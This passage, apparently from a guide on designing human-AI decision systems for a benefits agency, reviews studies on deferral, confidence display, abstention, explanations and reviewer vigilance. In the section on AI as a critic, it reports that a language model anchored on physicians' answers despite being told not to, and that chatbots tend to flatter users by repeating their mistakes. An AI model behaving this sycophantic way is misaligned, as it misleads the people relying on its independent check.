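Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Most of the studies used a simulated AI. Three of the seven showed synergy. In one of these, on growths in the bowel, doctors were right 77 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who rejected good advice more often than they corrected errors.

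They call this failure a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI hinders synergy by weakening people's efforts to correct it. Their published counts do not fit that explanation well. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time. But when only the AI was right, they rejected its answer 59 to 84 per cent of the time. In the study of knee scans, radiologists corrected 202 errors and rejected good advice 238 times. These clinicians deferred to the AI too little, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis.

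A strong AI can therefore prevent synergy even if people remain vigilant, because it leaves them few errors to correct. Telling the radiologists to be more sceptical would probably have made their results worse.

### Why shared errors reduce the gain

The 1,000-case example assumed independent errors, but officers and models often make mistakes on the same files, because both rely on the same faulty records or because the model learned from the officers' past decisions.

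Suppose the officer and the AI are still right on 800 and 900 files, but are both wrong on 60 files instead of 20. Both are now right on 760, only the AI on 140 and only the officer on 40. Even if she resolved every disagreement correctly, she would get 940 right, compared with 980 when their errors were independent. If she again accepts 70 per cent of the good advice and 30 per cent of the misleading advice, she gets 886 right, 14 fewer than the AI alone. The only change is that she and the AI are wrong on the same files more often.

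In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar describe research that found a similar limit. A person and an AI can gain from combining their predictions if the gap in their accuracy stays below a threshold, which falls as their predictions become more correlated. A much less accurate partner can still help if it makes different errors.

Synergy can therefore fail because the two sets of answers contain nothing worth combining, or because the person combines them badly. Steyvers and Kumar suggest finding out which by comparing the person's final decisions with a statistical combination of the separate human and AI answers. If even the statistical combination is no better than the AI, training officers to use advice better will not produce synergy. The agency would have to give them information the model lacks, such as a conversation with the claimant, or train a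 model that makes different errors from theirs. But the model should perhaps not be too different, since people may dismiss advice that is too unlike their own judgment.

### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts combine an AI's evidence with their own. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. In two of the three versions of the experiment, radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI.

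The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. The best statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own assessments scored higher, at 0.88.

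The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' opinion by 4 per cent.

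Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the statistical model that best fitted their behaviour, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 means taking the evidence at full strength. On its own, this mistake would have made the AI less useful, but it could not have made the radiologists worse.

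The radiologists' other mistake was treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined. A benefits officer does the same if she notices a large deposit, sees that the model has flagged the claim because of that deposit, and counts the flag as a second reason for suspicion. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas someone who allowed for the overlap would on average have lowered them. This explains how people can give an AI too little weight overall and still be misled by it.

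Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. They calculated this from the experimental data and did not test it in a hospital. The conclusion also rests on average results, and 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI. If people could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to both. An agency should therefore test its own officers before it stops showing them a model's output.

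### Five ways to divide the files

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the disappointing average mainly reflects that arrangement. An agency can use other arrangements, and different ones for different cases.

The table compares several arrangements for the 1,000 files on which the officer and the AI make independent errors. The last two totals depend on further assumptions.

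| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Times an officer reads a file |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 800 | 1,000 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 |
| Officer decides with the AI's advice | 878 or 902 | 1,000 |
| AI first, with 200 uncertain files passed to an officer | 920 | 200 |
| Officer and AI decide separately, and a second officer settles disagreements | 928 | 1,260 |

**AI alone.** If a model is much more accurate than the officers, letting it decide may produce the fewest errors at the lowest cost. In the 2024 meta-analysis, adding a person to a stronger AI worsened results on average. But with the AI alone, all 100 of its errors stand, including 80 in cases the officer would have got right. Nobody would notice a broken-leg case or a rule change that has made the model out of date. This arrangement therefore best suits decisions that are easy to reverse and whose outcomes the agency later learns,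 such as which of two forms to send a claimant.

The law may also require a person to decide. In that case the agency should compare the officer's decisions with advice to the officer's decisions without it. Advice raises the number of correct decisions from 800 to 878, which is a large improvement even though it falls short of the AI's 900.

**The person alone.** An officer should decide without the model when she has important information it lacks and its prediction would add little. For example, if a claim depends on whether a couple live together, the decision may rest almost entirely on an interview. Withholding the model's output also prevents her from counting the same evidence twice. The disadvantage is that the model cannot correct any of her errors or reduce the inconsistency between her decisions and her colleagues'. The agency may also miss a real gain in accuracy. The people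 who classified birds were better than the AI and improved further with its help.

**AI first, with uncertain cases passed on.** The AI decides the files on which it is confident and passes the rest to a person, which computer scientists call deferral. Suppose it is uncertain about 200 of the 1,000 files, and 60 of its 100 errors are among them. It is right on 760 of the 800 files it keeps, but would be right on only 140 of the 200 it passes on. If the officer is right on 80 per cent of those 200, she gets 160 right, and the total is 920. She also reads 200 files instead of 1,000, so she can spend longer on each.

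There is a gain only if she is more accurate than the AI on the files she receives, and files that are hard for the AI may also be hard for her. If she is right on 70 per cent of them, she adds nothing to the AI's 900, and if she is right on 60 per cent, the total falls to 880. An agency should therefore measure officers' accuracy on the uncertain files separately. It should also test whether officers do better without seeing the AI's prediction, since uncertain predictions were the ones that misled the radiologists.

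Deferral also requires the AI to identify the files it is likely to get wrong. If its 100 errors were spread evenly, it would get 180 of any 200 files right, while the officer would get only 160 right. Chatbots may be especially unsuitable if the agency relies on the confidence they state. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models mostly gave confidence levels of 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right. Newer models may do better, but an agency has to check this on its own files.

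Even if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, officers will never see the files on which it is confidently wrong, as it may be in a broken-leg case. The agency can estimate how often this happens by sending officers a random sample of the confident files. Researchers have tried to train models to defer to a person exactly when the person would do better, but Campagner and colleagues cite work showing that finding the best such arrangement is in general computationally infeasible. In practice, an agency will have to settle for a threshold that works well on past files.

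**The person and the AI can do separate sub-tasks.** For example, the AI could add up the deposits in a year of bank statements while the officer asks the claimant what the deposits were for. Each does the part it does better, and the officer does not have to choose between two complete answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think many of the disappointing experiments might have gone better this way.

There is little direct evidence. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned sub-tasks in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, measured against people alone (p = 0.005) and against the better of the person and the AI (p = 0.031). With so many comparisons, the second result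 could easily be due to chance.

Drafting may be a good place to start. In the 2024 analysis, results were better when people created something than when they chose between options (g = 0.19 compared with −0.27), although the gain for creative tasks was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that much creative work contains routine parts that AI can do at least as well as people. In a letter suspending a payment, the AI could fill in the standard paragraphs on appeal rights and the officer write the reason for the decision.

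When a person and an AI divide the work, an error in one part can carry over into the next. If the AI counts a transfer between the claimant's own accounts as income, the officer may ask sensible questions about a wrong total. She is less likely to notice the error than if she had added up the deposits herself. The agency therefore has to check the accuracy of each part as well as the final decision.

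**A fixed rule can combine two separate judgments.** The officer and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and the rule produces the result. Neither can mislead the other, and the officer does not have to decide how much weight to give the AI. The radiologists' unaided assessments were more useful when the researchers combined them statistically with the AI's predictions than when the radiologists tried to combine the two themselves.

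The rule needs to use some information about the individual file. If it is based only on the AI's higher overall accuracy, the agency will follow the AI in every disagreement and get 900 files right, which makes the officer's work pointless. The rule could take account of how confident the officer and the AI each are, or send disagreements to a second officer who has not seen either answer. If the second officer is right on 80 per cent of the 260 disputed files, the agency will get 928 right in total. But these files are probably harder than average, and if she is right on fewer than 70 per cent, the agency would do about as well or better by following the AI.

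Simpler rules are useful when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are improper, and the officer and the AI are as accurate on these as on the rest. The AI alone would catch 180 improper claims and wrongly suspend 80 valid ones. If the agency suspends a payment only when both recommend it, it catches 144 improper claims and wrongly suspends 16 valid ones. If it suspends when either recommends it, it catches 196 but wrongly suspends 224. Requiring agreement makes sense for suspensions that could make a tenant lose her home, while acting on either recommendation better suits an easy first step such as asking for another document.

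The main drawback is that an officer has to read every file, including the many that the AI would have gotten right. She may also answer differently once she knows that a formula will use her judgment. If she thinks the AI is too harsh, for example, she could overstate her confidence to outweigh it. Agarwal and colleagues mention that people might answer strategically, but leave this to later research. A fixed rule also cannot account for a good reason that she has no way to enter, so she needs a way to raise a broken-leg case.

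### Choosing by group of files

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a gain across a whole set of cases can hide losses in particular groups. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 files, but on only 140 of the 200 from self-employed claimants, while officers are right on 160 of those 200. Letting the AI decide every file would produce 20 more wrong decisions among self-employed people than leaving their claims to officers, and the overall figure would not show this. Sending those claims to officers and the rest to the AI would raise the total number of correct decisions to 920.

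Two poor decision-makers can also achieve synergy, because they only have to do better together than either does alone. An officer who is right on 55 per cent of files and a model that is right on 60 per cent might reach 65 per cent together, which is still too low to justify suspending anyone's payment. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers usually ignore the work needed to achieve a gain. In the 1,000-case example, having the officer read every file with the AI's advice produced two more correct decisions than the AI alone. At ten minutes per file, she would spend about 167 hours to gain those two decisions, and she might help more claimants by spending that time on the files where the AI does worst.

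## Choosing what the AI shows, and when

When an agency gives a file to both an officer and a model, it has to decide what the officer sees and when. The model's prediction can appear before she opens the file or after she has recorded her own answer. It can be a bare recommendation, a percentage, a page of reasoning or a list of objections to what she wrote. Changing the display is usually cheaper than building a better model, and in some experiments it has changed people's accuracy by about ten percentage points. But a display that helps officers question wrong advice can also make them doubt advice that is right, so the best choice depends on whether they more often accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

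### Advice first or own answer first

Asking the officer to record her own answer before she sees the recommendation is meant to keep her from anchoring on it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for controlling when people see AI advice. Its online participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants still accepted some wrong advice, but less often than others who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs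 that protected them most, so an agency that introduces such a design should expect complaints.

A later experiment with physicians found no benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers reduced its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then 0. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only 12.5 per cent of them said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

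One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve its performance. In the final block, every answer the AI gave was wrong, so participants could be right only by rejecting it. The group that formed its own view first was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first, so both groups resisted the AI to some extent.

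Differences between the two studies may explain the conflict. Recording an answer first protects people only if the answer is good. In the final block the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, so a physician may have reached a wrong answer alone and then found it harder to abandon. The AI had also been right nine times out of ten at the start, which gave physicians time to learn to trust it before it failed. Chance may have played a part too, because a 13-point gap in one block is not very surprising with 48 people split between two groups. Neely adds that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The study is therefore weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it is a good reason not to rely on that step alone.

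People seem to defer more to an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians did this. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

Deferring more is useful if the AI is usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent after seeing it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did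 8.9 per cent better (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored about 87 per cent, so physicians had good reason to follow it. The researchers did not deliberately insert errors, so the trial does not show which order protects better against wrong advice.

Advice may also be of little use if it comes after people have formed their own view. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they arrived before the physicians had formed a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. An officer who has already written "valid claim" may defend that answer even when the model has found a real problem.

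The earlier example of 1,000 files shows why the relative accuracy of the officer and the model matters. If the model is right on 900 files, only the model is right on 180 and only the officer is right on 80. Suppose that showing the advice first raises her acceptance of good advice from 70 to 85 per cent and of misleading advice from 30 to 50 per cent. She gains 27 right answers and loses 16. If the model were right on only 700 files, only the model would be right on 140 and only the officer on 240, so the same change would gain 21 right answers and lose 48. An agency with a strong model may do better to show the advice first, whereas one with a weak or untested model has more reason to ask for the officer's answer first.

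Answering first also added an average of 57 seconds to each case in Everett and colleagues' trial, though that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds per file would take about an hour a day from an officer who decides forty files. The agency could save most of that time by asking for a first answer only where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

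### Advice on request

A third option is to show the advice only when the officer asks for it. This avoids interrupting her on files she can easily decide, and she may read the evidence before she asks. But she has to recognise that she needs help, and an officer who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask. An alert about a problem she has not noticed would be almost useless if it waited for her request. Voluntary tools can also fall out of use, as the AI stethoscope did in most of the British practices that received it. An agency can combine the two approaches by showing routine advice on request and automatically showing the kinds of warnings that have usually proved correct.

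### Prompts to look again

Some prompts ask people to argue against the advice. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) had car experts value a used car after hearing someone else's high or low estimate. The estimate influenced them less if they first named reasons why it might be wrong. An officer could likewise name one fact that counts against suspending a payment before she accepts a recommendation to suspend it. The step should come before accepting the advice, since Beck and colleagues found that people made fewer corrections when correcting took more work. If she has to do this on every file, she may soon paste in the same sentence each time, so the agency should save it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

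A prompt can also signal which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It follows their 2025 trial, in which flawed ChatGPT suggestions lowered physicians' scores. The 72 physicians in the new trial had also received AI training. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

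The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a rating for each recommendation and ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which gave them a general idea of how far to trust it. Each rating was an average of the output of three language models from different families, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

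This is encouraging, but the trial does not show that a reminder to be careful would work as well. The ratings gave physicians new information that amounted to a second opinion from three other models. Physicians may have done better because they knew what to check, or because they stopped trusting recommendations with low ratings. They also saw the ratings and the benchmark figure together, so the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure helped.

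The researchers' summary gives no separate result for the three cases in which the advice was right. An agency would need that result, because a warning on a right recommendation may lead an officer to reject it. For example, a model might make 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. If warnings appeared on 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 180 of the 900 right ones, rejecting every flagged recommendation would prevent 80 errors but create 180, so officers would have to check the flagged files carefully.

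Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. If several models learned from similar text, they may make the same mistake and give it a high rating. The officer would then see a green light beside a wrong recommendation and might check it less than she would without a rating. Before using such warnings, an agency should test them on mistakes its model has actually made. It will also have to pay for the extra models and wait for their ratings.

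### Confidence that separates right from wrong

A model can show how confident it is in each answer, and two properties determine whether this helps. The first is calibration, the match between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated model shows 90 per cent confidence on many files, it is right on about 90 per cent of them. The second is metacognitive sensitivity, which means the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

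Suppose two models each answer the same yes-or-no question correctly on 66 of 100 files, and an officer deciding alone is right on 70 per cent of files, whatever the model shows. The first model shows 66 per cent confidence on every file. It is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help her tell which answers to doubt, so the best she can do is ignore it and expect 70 right answers. The second model shows 90 per cent confidence on 40 files and is right on 36 of them, and shows 50 per cent on the other 60 and is right on 30. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it is much more useful, because she can expect 78 right answers if she follows it on the 40 files and decides the other 60 herself.

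Suppose the second model is overconfident and shows 99 per cent where it should show 90, and 80 where it should show 50. Its confidence still separates the better answers from the worse ones, but a new officer would wrongly treat 80 per cent as a good reason to accept. The developer can correct the displayed figures by comparing them with past results. This would not help the first model, because it gives every file the same figure. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain that improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model's design or training.

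They measured sensitivity as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In each of 100 trials, the 110 online participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They recorded their answer and confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own, and then learned the right answer.

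| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Four of the AIs were equally accurate, but people did better as the AI's confidence became a better guide to its errors. The fifth AI was less accurate, yet people did better with it than with any of the more accurate AIs whose sensitivity was 0.89 or lower. A buyer who compares products only by accuracy could therefore choose the one that helps officers less. This applies only if the officer can do better than guessing, since someone who is guessing should always follow the more accurate model.

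The participants did not use the information perfectly. With the AI that was right 66 per cent of the time and had a sensitivity of 0.99, they were right 78 per cent of the time. They could have reached about 84 per cent by following its confident answers and keeping their own for the rest, if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. They also learned after every trial whether they had been right, like the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment who received payment and feedback, so they could work out what the AI's confidence meant. Benefits officers rarely get such feedback.

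The agency can partly replace that feedback by showing how earlier files with the same score turned out. "Of 100 past claims with this score, 62 were improper" is harder to misread than "risk score 80". Chatbots need particular care, since Li and Steyvers found that sensitivity varied widely among the language models they examined and was not perfectly related to accuracy. A developer may get a better signal from the probabilities a model assigns to its words, or from how often its answer changes between runs, than from the confidence it states. Developers still need to check both signals against known outcomes, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

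### Coarser advice

An officer could see a band, such as "low", "medium" or "high", or a colour instead of a percentage. Bands are quicker to read and avoid suggesting that a score of 63 differs meaningfully from one of 64. They can also hide the middling predictions that misled Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. For example, a designer could show "condition unlikely" when the predicted probability is low and nothing when it is middling.

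Showing bands instead of exact scores loses information. If the "high" band begins at 70, a claim scoring 71 looks the same to the officer as one scoring 98, but different from one scoring 69. Whoever sets the boundary also makes part of the decision for her. Physicians in the nudge trial saw a number and a colour together, so the trial doesn't show that a colour alone would have helped as much. An agency that uses bands should print how often past claims in each band proved improper, and could let officers click to see the exact score.

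### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI abstains when it withholds advice, usually because its confidence is low. In the two-model example, the second model could abstain on the 60 files where it is right only half the time. This would remove 30 wrong recommendations and 30 right ones, and the officer could reach 78 right answers without interpreting a percentage.

People may react differently to the remaining advice once they know that the AI sometimes withholds it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision, and the other knew that its AI would advise on only some of them. The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups. Any difference in acceptance therefore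 came from how people reacted to abstention.

When the AI sometimes abstained, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, while those who didn't tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgment. In their account, abstention spared confident people some of that effort but left less confident people to decide without help they wanted. Over repeated decisions, people who considered themselves experts also became less willing to accept advice, but abstention slowed that decline.

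Accepting more advice was desirable in this experiment because the advice was always sound. If an AI abstains at the wrong times, experienced officers could become more willing to accept its errors. Participants also rated their own expertise, which may not match their actual expertise, and the evidence that abstention made them more accurate is only exploratory. An agency might have the AI abstain for experienced officers who dismiss too many recommendations, and give new officers other help, such as a checklist or a colleague to ask, on files where the model has no advice to offer.

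Abstention can also cause omission errors if an officer takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The screen should distinguish "The software checked this claim and found no problem" from "The software could not assess this claim". Officers need extra time for claims the software could not assess, because these are probably harder than average.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation may help an officer notice that a recommendation rests on a misread bank statement, or it may just make the recommendation more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations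 do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

Experts can miss errors even when an explanation should reveal them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to work out why patients had been admitted to hospital with acute breathing problems. The researchers deliberately biased some of the image models that gave advice. For example, one tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, which could have shown them that it had relied on the wrong areas.

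The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, as Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* also reports. With the heat maps, the loss was about nine points, and the difference between the two losses could easily have been due to chance. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not why, so a clinician who sees a bright patch over the lungs may assume that the output was based on the same signs they would have looked for there.

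Explanations help more when checking an answer is easier than working it out. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, a highlighted route reduced over-reliance because people could trace it and see whether it crossed a wall. It made little difference on easy mazes, where people could easily find the route themselves. An explanation such as "The pattern of deposits resembles past fraud" gives the officer nothing to trace. "Two deposits of £412 from Hill's Bakery, on 3 and 17 March, do not appear on the claim form" directs her to two lines of a statement that she can check in under a minute. But it may keep her from looking at the rest of the statement, where a transfer to a landlord might explain the money.

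Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of a language model's explanation matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis for each. Some worked without AI, while the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with any errors left in.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
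|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct, which mattered less than whether the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped the radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. That conclusion fits the comparison with the ranked list but not the comparison with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation.

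Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. They point out that this also excludes the cases where the format could matter most. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones, so the rates of following wrong advice may depend as much on those cases as on the formats.

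When the radiologists saw a ranked list, they followed the top diagnosis most of the time even when it was wrong, so showing several possibilities doesn't necessarily keep people's minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so that people stop thinking about anything missing from it. An officer who sees "wages, gift or loan repayment" beside a deposit may never consider that it is a refund from the agency. A list should end with an empty line for the officer's own suggestion, though that remedy also needs testing.

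The step-by-step answers take longer to read, averaging 189 words compared with 63 for the bare diagnoses. The explanations may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, since a language model can write a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached another way. Checking the cited facts against the file is therefore safer than judging whether the argument sounds reasonable.

### AI as a critic

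An AI can also comment on the officer's answer instead of supplying one. If she has written "Suspend: undeclared wages", the software might point out that the deposit came from someone with the claimant's surname. She would have to do the first analysis herself, and would then have specific facts to check. She could not simply copy the AI's answer, although she could soon infer it if the AI only ever objected to one conclusion.

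Everett and colleagues tested an AI that gave both its own answer and a critique of the physician's. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on every diagnosis. Physicians could question it before giving a final answer. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent with ordinary references and 82 per cent after using the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so using the AI also led physicians to abandon some good answers.

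The trial cannot show that the critique caused the improvement, because every physician also saw the AI's own diagnoses. The score without AI came from the group that answered before seeing the AI's output, so part of that group's improvement could come from taking a second look. An earlier trial used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant benefit, which Everett and colleagues take as evidence for their design. But 32 per cent of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later trial, and experience may account for some of the difference in results.

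In their transcripts, the AI also anchored on the physician. When it received the physician's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of 29 cases, compared with 3 per cent of 29 matched cases where the AI went first. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because their training rewards answers that people like. If an officer asks a chatbot to check a mistaken decision, it may therefore repeat her mistake in more polished wording and make her more confident in it.

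The agency can prevent this by having the software analyse the file and save its analysis before it receives the officer's answer, then compare the two. Telling the model to be independent is not enough. When physicians answered first, the AI also left out the required joint analysis in about 10 per cent of cases, so the software should check that the comparison is there before it lets the officer continue.

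A critic takes more time than a recommendation because the officer has to write an answer, read the objections and perhaps revise. It would suit a contested suspension better than a routine change of address. To find out whether critique works by itself, an agency will have to compare it with a plain recommendation on the same files, including some where the AI wrongly objected to an officer's correct first answer.

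| Choice | Error it targets | Error it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the officer reads the file | Rejecting right advice or overlooking what the model found | Reading the evidence to fit wrong advice |
| Officer's own answer first | Anchoring on wrong advice | Defending a wrong first answer against right advice |
| Advice on request | Relying on advice that she does not need | Not asking when confident but wrong |
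| Naming a reason against the advice | Accepting wrong advice without thought | Talking herself out of right advice |
| Warning on doubtful recommendations | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice that carries a warning, or trusting wrong advice that carries none |
| Confidence figure | Trusting all advice equally | Accepting a wrong answer stated with high confidence |
| Bands or colours | Reading too much into small differences in score | Treating very different files alike |
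| Abstention | Following unreliable advice, or tiring of advice altogether | Taking silence to mean that nothing is wrong |
| Explanation with facts to check | Accepting advice based on a misread file | Overlooking evidence that the explanation leaves out |
| Ranked list of possible answers | Settling on one answer too soon | Overlooking an answer that is not on the list |
| Critique of the officer's answer | Missing a flaw in her own reasoning | Giving up a right answer, or gaining confidence from an AI that merely agrees |

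## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

A prompt to check the advice protects claimants only if the officer still checks after months of finding almost nothing wrong. People do this kind of work badly because they overlook problems that seldom occur, and they may gradually lose the skill to recognise them. A better model makes errors rarer, so improving the software can make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

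### Long watches and rare errors

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

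People miss rare things even when they have plenty of time to find them. A benefits officer has that time, because a file stays on the screen until the officer closes it, whereas a double step is over in a moment. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. This low-prevalence effect also appears when targets are less rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 per cent of targets that appeared in half the trials, but 40 per cent of those that appeared in a tenth. Cancers in North American breast screening are rarer than the targets in either experiment, at three or four per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image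 perception*.

People might miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that no target was there (g = −1.80, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller. Professional radiologists and security officers did not show a reliably smaller shift than novices.

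The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare targets are. Without feedback, people who sort borderline items can shift the other way, counting more of them as targets as clear examples become scarce. A benefits officer who seldom sees a real error and never hears how her decisions turned out might therefore start rejecting recommendations that are merely unusual, so the agency has to count her false alarms as well as her misses.

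Adding reviewers may not help, because the rarity of errors affects them all in the same way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1 per cent of these cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three reviewers independently has a 49 per cent chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 48.5 per cent of the time. If one reviewer's objection were enough to escalate a file, the three would catch 87 per cent of errors, but they would also raise more false alarms.

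### Better automation and less careful people

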